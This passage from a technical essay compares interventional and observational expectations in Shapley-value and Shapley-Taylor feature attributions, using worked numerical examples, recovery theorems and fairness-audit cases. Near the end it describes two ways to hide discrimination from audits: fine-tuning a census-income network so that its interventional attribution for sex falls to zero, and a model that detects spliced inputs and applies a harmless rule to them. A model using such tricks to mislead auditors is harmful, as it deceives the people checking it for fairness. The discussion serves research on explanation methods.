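| Main effect of 1 | $\beta_1x_1-\beta_{12}\rho$ | $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2\rho x_1+\beta_{12}\rho(x_1^2-1)$ |
| Main effect of 2 | $\beta_2x_2-\beta_{12}\rho$ | $\beta_2x_2+\beta_1\rho x_2+\beta_{12}\rho(x_2^2-1)$ |
| Pair | $\beta_{12}(x_1x_2+\rho)$ | $\beta_{12}(x_1x_2+\rho-\rho x_1^2-\rho x_2^2)-\rho(\beta_2x_1+\beta_1x_2)$ |

With only two features, there are no larger groups whose effects must be shared among pairs, so the pair's attribution equals its Möbius coefficient. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same terms for arbitrary means and variances, and their formulas reduce to these when the means are 0 and the variances are 1. Setting $\rho=0$ makes the two columns identical.

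The observational main effect of feature 1 exceeds the interventional one by

$$\rho x_1\,(\beta_2+\beta_{12}x_1).$$

The first factor, $\rho x_1$, is how far knowing feature 1 shifts our expectation of feature 2. The bracket is the model's slope in feature 2 at that value of feature 1. The gap therefore requires both a correlation in the data and a model that responds to the other feature. In the model $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, for example, the slope in feature 2 is $1+x_1$, and the two main effects of feature 1 coincide at $x_1=-1$, where the model ignores feature 2:

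| $x_1$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional main effect, $\rho=0.5$ | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Observational main effect, $\rho=0.5$ | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The interventional curve is a straight line and the observational one is a parabola. The observational main effect always averages zero over the population, while the interventional one averages $-\beta_{12}\rho$, here −0.5. This is because the interventional effect is measured from a mean prediction that includes the correlation between the two features, and fixing one feature for everyone removes that correlation.

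### A feature the model does not use

Let $\beta_1=2$ and set the other two coefficients to zero, so the model is $2x_1$. With $\rho=0.5$ and the input $(1,1)$, the prediction is 2 and the mean is 0.

| | Main effect of 1 | Main effect of 2 | Pair | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2, 0 |
| Observational | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.5, 0.5 |

Feature 2 has an observational main effect of 1 because, given only that feature 2 equals 1, the expected value of feature 1 is 0.5 and the expected output is 1. Once feature 1 is known, feature 2 adds no information about the output. The two main effects sum to 3, which counts the same information twice, and the pair's interaction of −1 removes the excess. The next two sections discuss whether feature 2 should get any credit.

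Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern in a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional Shapley values for body mass index were zero, but the observational ones were not, because it correlates with features the model uses.

Langbein and colleagues state the general version for survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death. A feature that has no direct effect but depends on one that does has a zero marginal component and a nonzero conditional component. The claim about the conditional component needs a slightly stronger condition than dependence. In the model $2x_1$, for example, the observational main effect of feature 2 is still zero if feature 2 tells us only about the spread of feature 1 and not about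 its mean.

When the correlations are strong, observational main effects can become almost useless for telling features apart. Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a model to data from the function

$$2x_1+2x_2+2x_3+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3,$$

with a fourth feature that does nothing, and explained the input at which all four features equal 1. At a correlation of 0.9 between every two features, all four had about equally large main effects. For the exact function, the observational main effects are 6.5 for each of the first three features and 6.4 for the idle one. They sum to 25.9, while the prediction is only 7.1 above the mean, so the pair attributions at order 2 must sum to −18.8. The interventional main effects are 2, 2, 2.9 and 0.

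### An interaction that changes sign

With all three coefficients equal to 1, the model is $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$. For the same $\rho=0.5$ and input $(1,1)$, the prediction is 3 and the mean prediction is 0.5.

| | Main effect of 1 | Main effect of 2 | Pair | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25, 1.25 |
| Observational | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.25, 1.25 |

The two explanations disagree about whether the features reinforce each other or overlap, and the Shapley values give no sign of it.

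A dataset of eight rows reproduces all these numbers. Three rows are $(1,1)$, three are $(-1,-1)$, one is $(1,-1)$ and one is $(-1,1)$. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. On these rows the model is an AND. It outputs 3 if both features are 1 and −1 otherwise, and its average output is 0.5.

We compute the interventional $v(\{1\})$ by setting feature 1 to 1 in all eight rows. The model then outputs 3 for four rows and −1 for the other four, so the average is 1. Adding feature 2 after feature 1 raises the value from 1 to 3, a gain of 2, compared with 0.5 when feature 2 comes first, so the features are complements, as expected for an AND.

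The observational $v(\{1\})$ is the average output over the four rows in which feature 1 is 1. Three of them output 3 and one outputs −1, so the average is 2. When feature 1 is 1, feature 2 is probably 1 as well, so learning feature 1 first already produces most of the increase. Learning feature 2 then adds only 1, compared with 1.5 when it comes first. The model's interaction is still positive, but the overlap in information between the two features outweighs it.

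The Shapley values are the same under both expectations here because the model, the input and the distribution are all symmetric in the two features, so each feature's value is half of the total of 2.5. In general, if switching to the observational expectation raises the main effects by $g_1$ and $g_2$, the pair attribution falls by $g_1+g_2$, and the Shapley value of feature 1 changes by $(g_1-g_2)/2$. In the unused-feature example, $g_1=0$ and $g_2=1$, so the Shapley value of feature 1 falls by 0.5 and that of feature 2 rises by 0.5.

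In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) use a close relative of this model, $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, to criticise the use of Shapley values alone. With a correlation of 0.3 and the input $(1,-0.7)$, feature 1 has an interventional main effect of 0.4, and its half of the pair attribution is −0.4. These cancel, so its Shapley value is zero, although the feature plainly matters. With the observational expectation and normal features, the main effect is 1.3, half of the pair attribution is −0.89, and the Shapley value is 0.41. This time the choice of expectation does change the Shapley value, but it changes the two separate terms more.

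These are not the only two ways to split the model. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) follows a generalisation that Giles Hooker proposed in 2007, which requires every interaction term to be uncorrelated with all functions of fewer of its features. For the model $2x_1$ it gives 2, 0 and 0, like the interventional expectation. For $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ the condition leads to the main effects

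$$x_i+\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}(x_i^2-1),$$

and at $(1,1)$ the attributions are 1, 1 and 0.5. The pair term lies between the other two answers. This decomposition also corresponds to a game, by the converse result of Bordt and von Luxburg, but its components are hard to compute when there are many dependent features.

### Averaging over baselines

The interventional game is the average of the baseline games that each use one row of the data as the reference input. Every Shapley-Taylor attribution is linear in $v$, so each interventional attribution is the average of the corresponding baseline attributions, each of which compares the input with one row. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) proves this for the Shapley value, and linearity extends the result to main effects and interactions of any order.

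The eight-row dataset contains only four different baselines. For the input $(1,1)$ they give:

| Baseline | Rows | Main effect of 1 | Main effect of 2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(-1,-1)$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| $(1,-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| $(-1,1)$ | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The pair attribution of 1.5 comes entirely from the three people for whom the output changes only when both features do. A reader who saw only the average might think each feature has a modest effect on everyone. *The Explanation Game* (2019) breaks attributions down into single-reference games like these to make clear what each one compares.

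Averaging the attributions gives a different result from using the mean of the data, $(0,0)$, as the baseline. With that baseline, both main effects and the pair attribution are 1. The product term causes the difference, because the average of $x_1x_2$ over the rows is 0.5, not $0\times0$.

As the first section's gender example showed, a feature gets no credit when the input shares the baseline's value for it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee found the same with an image classifier, where dark pixels received almost no credit against an all-black baseline and much more against 1,000 random training images. They also explained one model's prediction of an older man's mortality risk using two reference populations. Age and sex dominated the explanation when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, the effect of sex disappeared, age mattered less and physical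 activity mattered more.

The observational expectation also averages over rows, but the rows change with $S$. In the eight-row dataset, $v(\{1\})$ uses the four rows where feature 1 equals 1, and $v(\{2\})$ uses the four where feature 2 equals 1. No fixed weighting of the four baselines could give a pair attribution of −0.5, because no baseline in the table gives a negative attribution.

### Pair terms in an additive model

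If a model is a sum of functions of single features, $f(x)=g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_n(x_n)$, then fixing feature 1 under the interventional expectation replaces the average of $g_1$ with $g_1(x_1)$ and leaves the other terms unchanged. The gain is the same whichever other features are already fixed, so the main effect of each feature $i$ is $g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$ and every pair attribution is zero.

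The same argument covers models with interactions. A component that uses only the features in $T$ cannot create a Möbius coefficient for any group that includes a feature outside $T$. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that if a model has no interactions among more than $k$ features, an order-$k$ Shapley-Taylor explanation recovers a representation of the model, however strongly the features depend on each other. This representation may differ from the one the programmer wrote. In the earlier example, the explanation of $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ has a constant of $\rho$, main effects of $x_1-\rho$ and $x_2-\rho$, and a pair term of $x_1x_2+\rho$.

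The theorem covers the observational expectation only if the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg show why with the model $x_1+x_2$ and correlated normal features. The observational main effects are $(1+\rho)x_1$ and $(1+\rho)x_2$, and the pair gets $-\rho(x_1+x_2)$, in agreement with the formulas above. For any additive model of two features, the observational pair term is

$$-\big(\mathbb{E}[g_2(X_2)\mid x_1]-\mathbb{E}[g_2(X_2)]\big)-\big(\mathbb{E}[g_1(X_1)\mid x_2]-\mathbb{E}[g_1(X_1)]\big).$$

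Each bracket is credit that one main effect has borrowed from the other feature, and the pair term cancels the borrowing.

With three features the cancellation goes a step further. Chen, Janizek and colleagues study the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, with standard normal features, and observe that correlation spreads the credit among the correlated features. Working out the order-2 explanations for a correlation of 0.5 shows what lies behind this:

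| Observational expectation | Main effects | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Only 2 and 3 correlated | 1, 3.5, 4 | 0, 0, −2.5 | 1, 2.25, 2.75 |
| All three correlated | 3.5, 4, 4.5 | −1.83, −2, −2.17 | 1.58, 2, 2.42 |

The interventional expectation gives the first row in all three cases. In the last row, the Shapley values are only moderately closer together, but the main effects total 12 instead of 6, and the pairwise interactions cancel the increase.

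The triple also has a Möbius coefficient of +2, because the pairs' coefficients sum to −8, which is 2 more than needed to cancel the surplus of 6. Shapley-Taylor adds a third of that coefficient, or 2/3, to each pair. Faith-Shap would also lower each main effect by a third of a point, so under the observational expectation the choice of index can matter even for a linear model.

Whether a model is additive also depends on which output we explain. Langbein and colleagues prove that the standard Cox survival model, which is additive in the logarithm of the hazard (the momentary risk of the event), has interactions in the hazard itself even when the features are independent. The exponential turns $x_1+x_2$ into the product $e^{x_1}e^{x_2}$. These interactions appear under both expectations. If the features are independent, explaining the log-hazard instead removes them.

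### What a negative pair term can mean

The unused-feature example gave an observational explanation of 2, 1 and −1. The model

$$2x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$$

with independent features gives exactly the same three numbers at $(1,1)$, for the same prediction of 2 and the same mean of 0. In this model, feature 2 has a real effect and a real negative interaction with feature 1. In the model $2x_1$ it has neither. Nobody could tell the two apart from the observational explanation alone.

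The interventional explanation does separate them, since it is 2, 0 and 0 for the model $2x_1$. But these values stay the same whatever the correlation, so they cannot show that feature 2 would have been a useful substitute for feature 1. An analyst who wants to know about both the model and the data can compute both explanations. For two features, the difference between the pair terms is exactly the part that comes from dependence, which is −1 in the unused-feature example and −2 in the example where the interaction changes sign.

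A negative interaction can have more than one meaning even when it comes from the model. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) argues that the existing indices do not distinguish two features that substitute for each other from a feature that switches another off. With a baseline of zeros and features that are 0 or 1, OR and the model $x_1(1-x_2)$ both have a pair attribution of −1 at $(1,1)$. The main effects distinguish these two models, since they are 1 and 1 for OR but 1 and 0 for $x_1(1-x_2)$.

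The interventional expectation keeps correlation from creating pair terms in an additive model only when the game explains a prediction. If $v(S)$ is the variance of the averaged prediction, correlation can give an additive model a pair term. For $x_1+x_2$, $v$ is 1 for each feature alone and $2+2\rho$ for both together, so the pair term is $2\rho$. Fumagalli and colleagues used this variance game to analyze house prices, found a negative interaction between latitude and longitude, and interpreted it as redundancy. The negative sign could also come from a negative correlation between the two main effects, which makes them partly cancel across the houses.

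*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) addresses the same confusion for predictive power, measured by squared error over a whole dataset. It splits the joint contribution of two groups of features into a part due to interactions in the model and a part due to dependence in the data, which reveals positive and negative parts that would otherwise cancel in the total.

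## The case for interventional expectations

People who favour the interventional expectation want an attribution to describe what a model does with its inputs. If a bank's program computes a score from income and debt, an explanation of the score should credit only income and debt, even if an applicant's age predicts both well. Chen, Janizek and colleagues call this being "true to the model". Correlations between age and income are facts about the applicants, so on this view they belong in a separate analysis.

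### Setting an input and observing a feature

Janzing and colleagues start from an ordinary causal problem. Suppose an outcome $Y$ depends on three variables that share a hidden common cause. People with a high $X_1$ then tend to have unusual values of $X_2$ and $X_3$ as well, so their average outcome reflects all three variables. To isolate the effect of $X_1$, someone has to set it by hand, which breaks its link with the other two. Write $R$ for the pair $(X_2,X_3)$. The two averages differ only in how they weight its possible values $r$:

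$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1=x_1]=\sum_r P(R=r\mid X_1=x_1)\;\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1=x_1,\,R=r],$$

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=\sum_r P(R=r)\;\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1=x_1,\,R=r].$$

They then apply this to a computer program. A person's true age and income may be related, but typing a different number into the age field does not change the income field. The average output is therefore the interventional expectation.

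If this is right, the 2017 SHAP paper was wrong to treat the interventional expectation as an approximation to the observational one. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional expectation is the correct quantity, so researchers who try to improve the software by estimating conditional distributions more accurately move its results further from that quantity. They add that a 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick already contained the idea, at least implicitly.

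Their simple example has two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with probability 1/2, and a model that reads only the first, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. At the input $(1,1)$ the two games are:

| | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Main effects | Pair | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 0 | 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Observational | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |

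The observational and interventional games differ only in $v(\{2\})$. Observing that feature 2 is 1 implies that feature 1 is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1 in the observational game. In the interventional game, setting feature 2 to 1 doesn't change the distribution of feature 1, so the expected output stays at 1/2. The two features are therefore interchangeable in the observational game, even though the program never reads feature 2.

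The causal argument shows that the marginal average is the effect of setting inputs, but not that everyone who asks for an explanation wants to know that effect. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) addresses this by trying to show that the observational version is unsound in itself. With two features and the observational $v$, if feature 1 causes feature 2, the causal Shapley value of feature 1 is $v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)$, and feature 2 gets the rest. If feature 2 causes feature 1, the roles are reversed. The observational Shapley values are the average of these two cases, so Rozenfeld concludes that using the method means inferring causation, in both directions at once, from correlation alone.

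The algebra is correct, but I don't think the conclusion follows. With two features, any Shapley value is an average over two orders of arrival. Someone who reads $v(\{1\})$ as the best prediction of the output from feature 1 assumes nothing about causes. The objection does apply to anyone who reads observational attributions as causal effects.

### Features the model ignores

In general, if $f$ ignores feature $i$, then overwriting that input doesn't change the output for any row of the data, so $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every set $S$. Feature $i$ is then a dummy in the interventional game. Every discrete derivative for a group containing $i$ is a difference between equal quantities, so the main effect of $i$ and its interaction terms of every order are zero. This is more informative than a Shapley value of zero, which can result from cancellation.

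The converse does not hold at a single input, because a feature that the model uses has a main effect of zero wherever its contribution equals the average. But if every Möbius coefficient involving $i$ is zero at every input, the model must ignore $i$, because the coefficients add up to $f$.

In the observational game, an unused feature can get credit without violating Shapley's dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns only players that never change $v$. In Janzing and colleagues' example, feature 2 changes the observational $v$ even though it never changes $f$.

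Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing on real data. They fitted a linear model to ten features of 442 diabetes patients, using a method that sets weak coefficients to zero. Only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement remained in the model, yet the observational Shapley values of the other seven features were also nonzero. They worry that an analyst auditing a model for fairness might conclude that it uses a forbidden feature when it does not.

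Part of that result comes from their estimator, which averages over the rows that match the patient exactly. If all of a patient's values are unique, any one of them identifies the patient, and $v(S)=f(x)$ for every non-empty $S$. All ten features then get equal Shapley values, whatever the model is. At order 2, each main effect equals the whole gap between the prediction and the average, and each of the 45 pairs gets −0.2 times that gap. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data can cause this. Matching patients approximately helps, but the results then depend on how close a match has to be. Better estimation would not remove all of the credit, because it also appears in Janzing and colleagues' example, where the distribution is known exactly.

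### Axioms for baseline games

Shapley's axioms say how attributions should depend on $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi instead state axioms in terms of the model $f$, the input $x$ and the baseline $b$, so that the axioms also constrain the choice of game. They keep efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry in this new form and add two more:

- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves its attribution unchanged.
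- Demand monotonicity: if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature's value in the input never lowers its attribution.

They prove that the Shapley value of the baseline game is the only method that satisfies these axioms, apart from some technical conditions. The proof reduces the problem to one that economists had already solved, that of sharing a cost among people with different demands. Scale invariance lets one move the baseline to zero and make every input value non-negative. Adding a steep enough linear function turns $f$ into a function that never decreases, and linearity then allows the added part to be subtracted again. (The printed corollary leaves efficiency off its list, but the theorem behind it includes it. Without efficiency, a method that gave every feature zero would also qualify.)

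The two extra axioms are needed because Shapley's four no longer determine a unique method when features are continuous. Integrated Gradients also satisfies the four, but it fails demand monotonicity. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros, it gives all the credit to whichever feature is smaller. Feature 1 therefore gets 0.9 at $(0.9,1)$ but 0 at $(5,1)$, even though raising it increased the output. Its baseline Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Changing either feature alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0, so the correct Shapley values at $(5,1)$ are 1/2 each, not the 2.5 and −1.5 that Sundararajan and Najmi print.

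The interventional game is an average of baseline games, and averaging preserves the dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity properties. The uniqueness theorem covers only a single baseline. Extending it to the interventional expectation requires the further assumption that comparing a person with a population means averaging the comparisons with its members. The theorem also applies only to single-feature attributions, not to interactions. Still, the Shapley-Taylor main effect in a baseline game is $f(x_i,b_{\text{rest}})-f(b)$, which never decreases as $x_i$ rises if $f$ is non-decreasing in $x_i$.

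The observational expectation can violate demand monotonicity badly. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model $100x_1+x_2$ and three equally likely inputs, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Working out the attributions to feature 2 gives:

| Input | Interventional main effect | Observational main effect | Observational Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | −0.67 | 32.67 | 16.08 |
| $(1,1)$ | 0.33 | −16.33 | −7.92 |

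Raising feature 2 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but its observational main effect falls by 49 because $x_2=0$ occurs only when $x_1=1$, which greatly increases the output. A reader who took the last two columns as a description of the model would get the direction of feature 2's effect wrong.

Sundararajan and Najmi also say, mistakenly, that the observational version fails linearity. The conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages, so the attributions add up as long as the set of features stays the same. In their counterexample, they explain $y^2$ as a function of $y$ alone and $x$ as a function of $x$ alone, and then explain $y^2+x$ with both features. The attributions to $y$ are 22.5, 0 and 13.25. If both features are included in all three explanations, the attributions are 11.25, 2 and 13.25, and the first two sum to the third.

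Their symmetry objection applies to both interventional and observational expectations. For $x_1+x_2$ with independent features and equal input values, the attributions differ if the features have different means. Janzing and colleagues reply that they should differ, because the value farther from its mean contributes more to the output's deviation from the average.

### Recovering an additive model

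A separate argument needs no causal language. It rests on the recovery theorem of Bordt and von Luxburg from the previous section: under the interventional expectation, an order-$k$ Shapley-Taylor explanation recovers a representation of an additive model of order $k$, however dependent the features are. Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values of order $k$ return the same component functions. To see why, write the model as

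$$f(x)=\sum_{|T|\le k}g_T(x_T),$$

where each $g_T$ uses only the features in $T$.

Each of these indices gives a group its own Möbius coefficient plus some multiple of the coefficients of groups with more than $k$ features, so it is enough to prove that the coefficients of those larger groups are zero.

Take a group $S$ with more than $k$ features and one component $g_T$. Since $T$ has at most $k$ members, some feature $i$ belongs to $S$ but not to $T$. Write $v_T(L)$ for the average of $g_T$ when the features in $L$ are known. Pairing each set $L$ that lacks $i$ with the same set plus $i$, the contribution of $g_T$ to $m(S)$ is

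$$\sum_{L\subseteq S\setminus\{i\}}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\big(v_T(L)-v_T(L\cup\{i\})\big).$$

Under the interventional expectation, setting feature $i$ does not change $g_T$, which does not use it, or the distribution of the features that $g_T$ does use, so every bracket is zero and so is $m(S)$. Under the observational expectation, learning $x_i$ may change our expectations for the features in $T$, and the brackets vanish in general only if the features are independent. The previous section's example of $x_1+x_2$ with correlated features illustrates the dependent case.

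The interventional half of the proof holds whichever rows of data fill in the absent features, whether that is the whole dataset, a hundred rows or a single baseline. Changing the rows only shifts each recovered curve up or down if the model has no interactions, but it can also move value between the pair terms and the main effects if the model has them.

Bordt and von Luxburg tested whether the result still holds under the approximations in standard software. They trained an additive model without interactions on census data from 133,549 people in California to predict whether a person's commute takes longer than 20 minutes. They then computed interventional Shapley values with the default settings of Kernel SHAP, a widely used sampling algorithm. They plotted these values for only one feature, area of work, and the points lay almost exactly on the model's own curve for that feature. This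 is good evidence that the software works on such a model. However, the test was at order 1, where the Shapley-Taylor index is the Shapley value, so it doesn't show how accurate estimated pair terms are.

Similar tests by Janzing and colleagues, on linear models, provide weaker evidence for interventional expectations. In simulations with 3 and 10 features, and with data from smartphone motion sensors, they compared interventional and observational Shapley values with $\beta_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, which they took as the true contribution of feature $i$. The interventional values came closer. However, that formula is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the observational values would have differed from it even if estimated perfectly.

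### Proxies and indirect discrimination

The main reply to the unused-feature argument is that a feature can matter without being an input. In redlining, lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods, using neighbourhood as a proxy for race. A model that uses only the postcode can discriminate in the same way. Its interventional attribution to race is zero for every applicant, which is accurate because race is not an input, but could wrongly reassure an auditor.

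Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call this the "indirect influence debate". They think the observational expectation naturally suits the view that a feature has influence if the model's actual inputs carry information about it. On that view, giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use is an advantage.

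They do not think this settles the matter, because observational Shapley values depend on which features the auditor includes. Suppose a sensitive feature has an exact duplicate that nobody considers sensitive, and their shared value raises the model's output 1 above average. The sensitive feature gets 1 if the auditor includes it alone, but each feature gets 1/2 if the auditor includes both, so two audits of effectively the same model give different numbers. The order-2 main effect avoids this particular problem. It is $v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)$, which involves no other feature, so it stays at 1, and the pair term is −1 because the features are duplicates.

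Defenders of interventional expectations respond by separating association with a protected class from influence on the model's output. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines proxy use as an intermediate result inside a program that is strongly associated with a protected class and also has a causal influence on the output. The association is a property of the data, but the influence is a property of the program, so testing it requires an intervention. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) defends the same separation from a legal perspective, arguing that the existence of a proxy proves neither that the model uses it nor that its use harms the protected group. An auditor can test a single feature, such as income, by varying its value and observing the output. This is harder when the proxy combines many features, because the auditor must first work out which combinations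 correspond to which social group.

Interventional attributions can also show where a disparity comes from, if the auditor knows who belongs to which group. For each person, they add up to $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Averaged over everyone in group $g$, they must add up to

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid G=g]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

which is the observational main effect of belonging to the group.

For example, suppose a risk score is 10 points for living in a flagged area plus 5 points for having a low income. In the first of two equally large groups, 80% live in flagged areas and 60% have low incomes. In the second, 20% live in flagged areas and 40% have low incomes. The first group's average score is 3.5 points above the overall average, so group membership has an observational main effect of 3.5. Averaging the interventional attributions over the same group gives 3 points for the area, 0.5 for income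 and 0 for membership. The observational main effect measures the disparity, which the averaged interventional attributions break down by the inputs that produce it. Neither the disparity nor this breakdown can be seen in a single applicant's interventional explanation.

Averages can still hide differences between groups. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, proposes comparing the full distributions of attributions across groups. The test is to train a second model to predict a person's group from the attributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first model fails Mougan Navarro's criterion of equal treatment.

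*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) raises a further problem for such audits. When a proxy such as postcode is strongly correlated with a legitimate feature such as income, retraining the model with a different random seed can reverse their order of importance. The paper recommends averaging attributions over many trained models, which makes sense for judging a training procedure. But two trained models may really rely on different features, and an auditor of a bank's deployed model needs to know which features that model relies on.

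### Where opinion stands

Researchers remain divided over interventional expectations. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) says that the interventional expectation began as an easy approximation and that some now prefer it in its own right, largely because it gives unused features zero, but the paper mainly uses the observational version. Rozenfeld considers the interventional version's remaining difficulties, such as unrealistic combinations of inputs, practical problems that better data and models can reduce. The developers of a package for observational Shapley values disagree, and warn in *shapr* (2025) that interventional values can mislead when features are highly dependent.

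*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP and similar tools use the interventional expectation by default, but it favours the observational one for asking which features carry information about a prediction. Sarpong and Commey think that every attribution method makes assumptions, and ask authors to report which expectation they used.

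A little evidence about what users find easiest to understand comes from the study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, where analysts rated one variant clearest. That variant draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution. The paper suggests that explanations true to the model may be easier for people to follow. However, this variant is not quite the interventional expectation, because it also ignores dependence among the absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with the model $x_1x_2$ and data split evenly between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. At $(1,1)$, the interventional expectation gives main effects of 0 and a pair term of 1/2, while separate draws give 1/4 for each of the three terms.

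## The case for observational expectations, and what divides the two sides

A model learns from data in which only some combinations of feature values occur, and people mostly use it on similar data. Supporters of the observational expectation think an explanation should describe how the model behaves on such inputs. The interventional expectation combines one person's feature values with another's, and many of the resulting inputs could never occur. The model's outputs on these inputs still affect the attribution, even though nobody trained or tested the model on them.

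Rozenfeld, who prefers the interventional expectation, notes that if one feature is age and another records whether someone has a driving licence, averaging over unrelated rows produces licensed drivers under 16. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which an analyst has added the product of two features as a third column. To compute the interventional $v(\{1,2\})$, a program keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ and takes the third value from another row, so it almost never equals $x_1x_2$.

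In a Shapley-Taylor explanation, the problem also affects the main effects, because $v(\{i\})$ is computed by putting the value $x_i$ into every row of the data. To find the main effect of being 15, the program sets everyone's age to 15, including that of pensioners and licensed drivers, and averages the model's outputs. Each of these inputs is a real row with only one value changed. Pair attributions also use larger sets of features, where half the values in an input may come from one person and half from another.

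### Models that agree on all real data

The previous section included two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with probability 1/2. All four models below give the same output on every input that can occur. At $(1,1)$, the observational explanation of each is 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, but the interventional explanations differ:

| Model | Main effect of 1 | Main effect of 2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
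| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_1+9(x_1-x_2)$ | 5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| $x_1+2(x_1-x_2)^2$ | 1.5 | 1 | −2 |

No test on real data could tell these models apart, so chance partly determines which one a training run produces. The last row reports a strong interaction that affects no prediction on real data. A defender of the interventional expectation can reply that every row is correct, because the four models do respond differently to the input $(1,0)$.

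Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generalize the argument in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, where the manifold is the region of realistic inputs. If a few hidden factors generate many features with little noise, the features satisfy constraints such as $x_1-x_2=0$. Adding the left side of such a constraint to any of the model's inputs leaves its output on real data unchanged but can change its output on spliced inputs. The observational expectation uses only inputs on the manifold, so it gives all these models the same explanation.

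Frye and colleagues also used this to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. They trained a neural network on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex changed. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Averaged over the dataset, the interventional Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the observational values were similar for both networks.

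The zero is arguably right, since the second network barely responds to the sex input and must be getting similar information from other columns, which is the proxy problem again. An attack that Kumar and colleagues attribute to Slack and others is harder to defend against. The attacker builds a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but detects spliced ones and applies a harmless rule to them. The interventional explanation then describes the harmless rule, although the model never applies it to a real person.

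### Explaining an outlier

The best experimental evidence from Frye and colleagues concerns an outlier detector. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy copy of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based detector, classified every point correctly.

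A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five features. Interventional explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Observational explanations had a much lower error rate. The interventional explanations failed because their calculation splices rows together. Splicing a row of zeros with a row of ones creates an outlier, so the calculation included many artificial outliers.

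The test favours the observational side because it uses the correlations in the data to define the right answer, but few people would name any other features as the reason.

Frye and colleagues report only Shapley values. For a perfect detector that outputs 1 for outliers and 0 otherwise, with negligible noise, the observational order-2 explanation is easy to work out. All 20 main effects are zero, because a single value near 0 or 1 is equally common among outliers and ordinary points. The pairs share the whole 0.99:

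| Pair | Number of pairs | Attribution to each |
|---|---|---|
| One of the first five and one of the others | 75 | 0.099 |
| Two of the first five | 10 | −0.297 |
| Two of the others | 105 | −0.033 |

A mismatch between two features reveals the outlier, so pairs with one feature from each side have positive values. Two features from the same side duplicate each other, so their pair has a negative value. Adding half the value of each pair that includes a feature gives Shapley values of 0.149 for the first five features and 0.017 for the rest, the ranking the test requires. The main effects alone do not explain the outlier.

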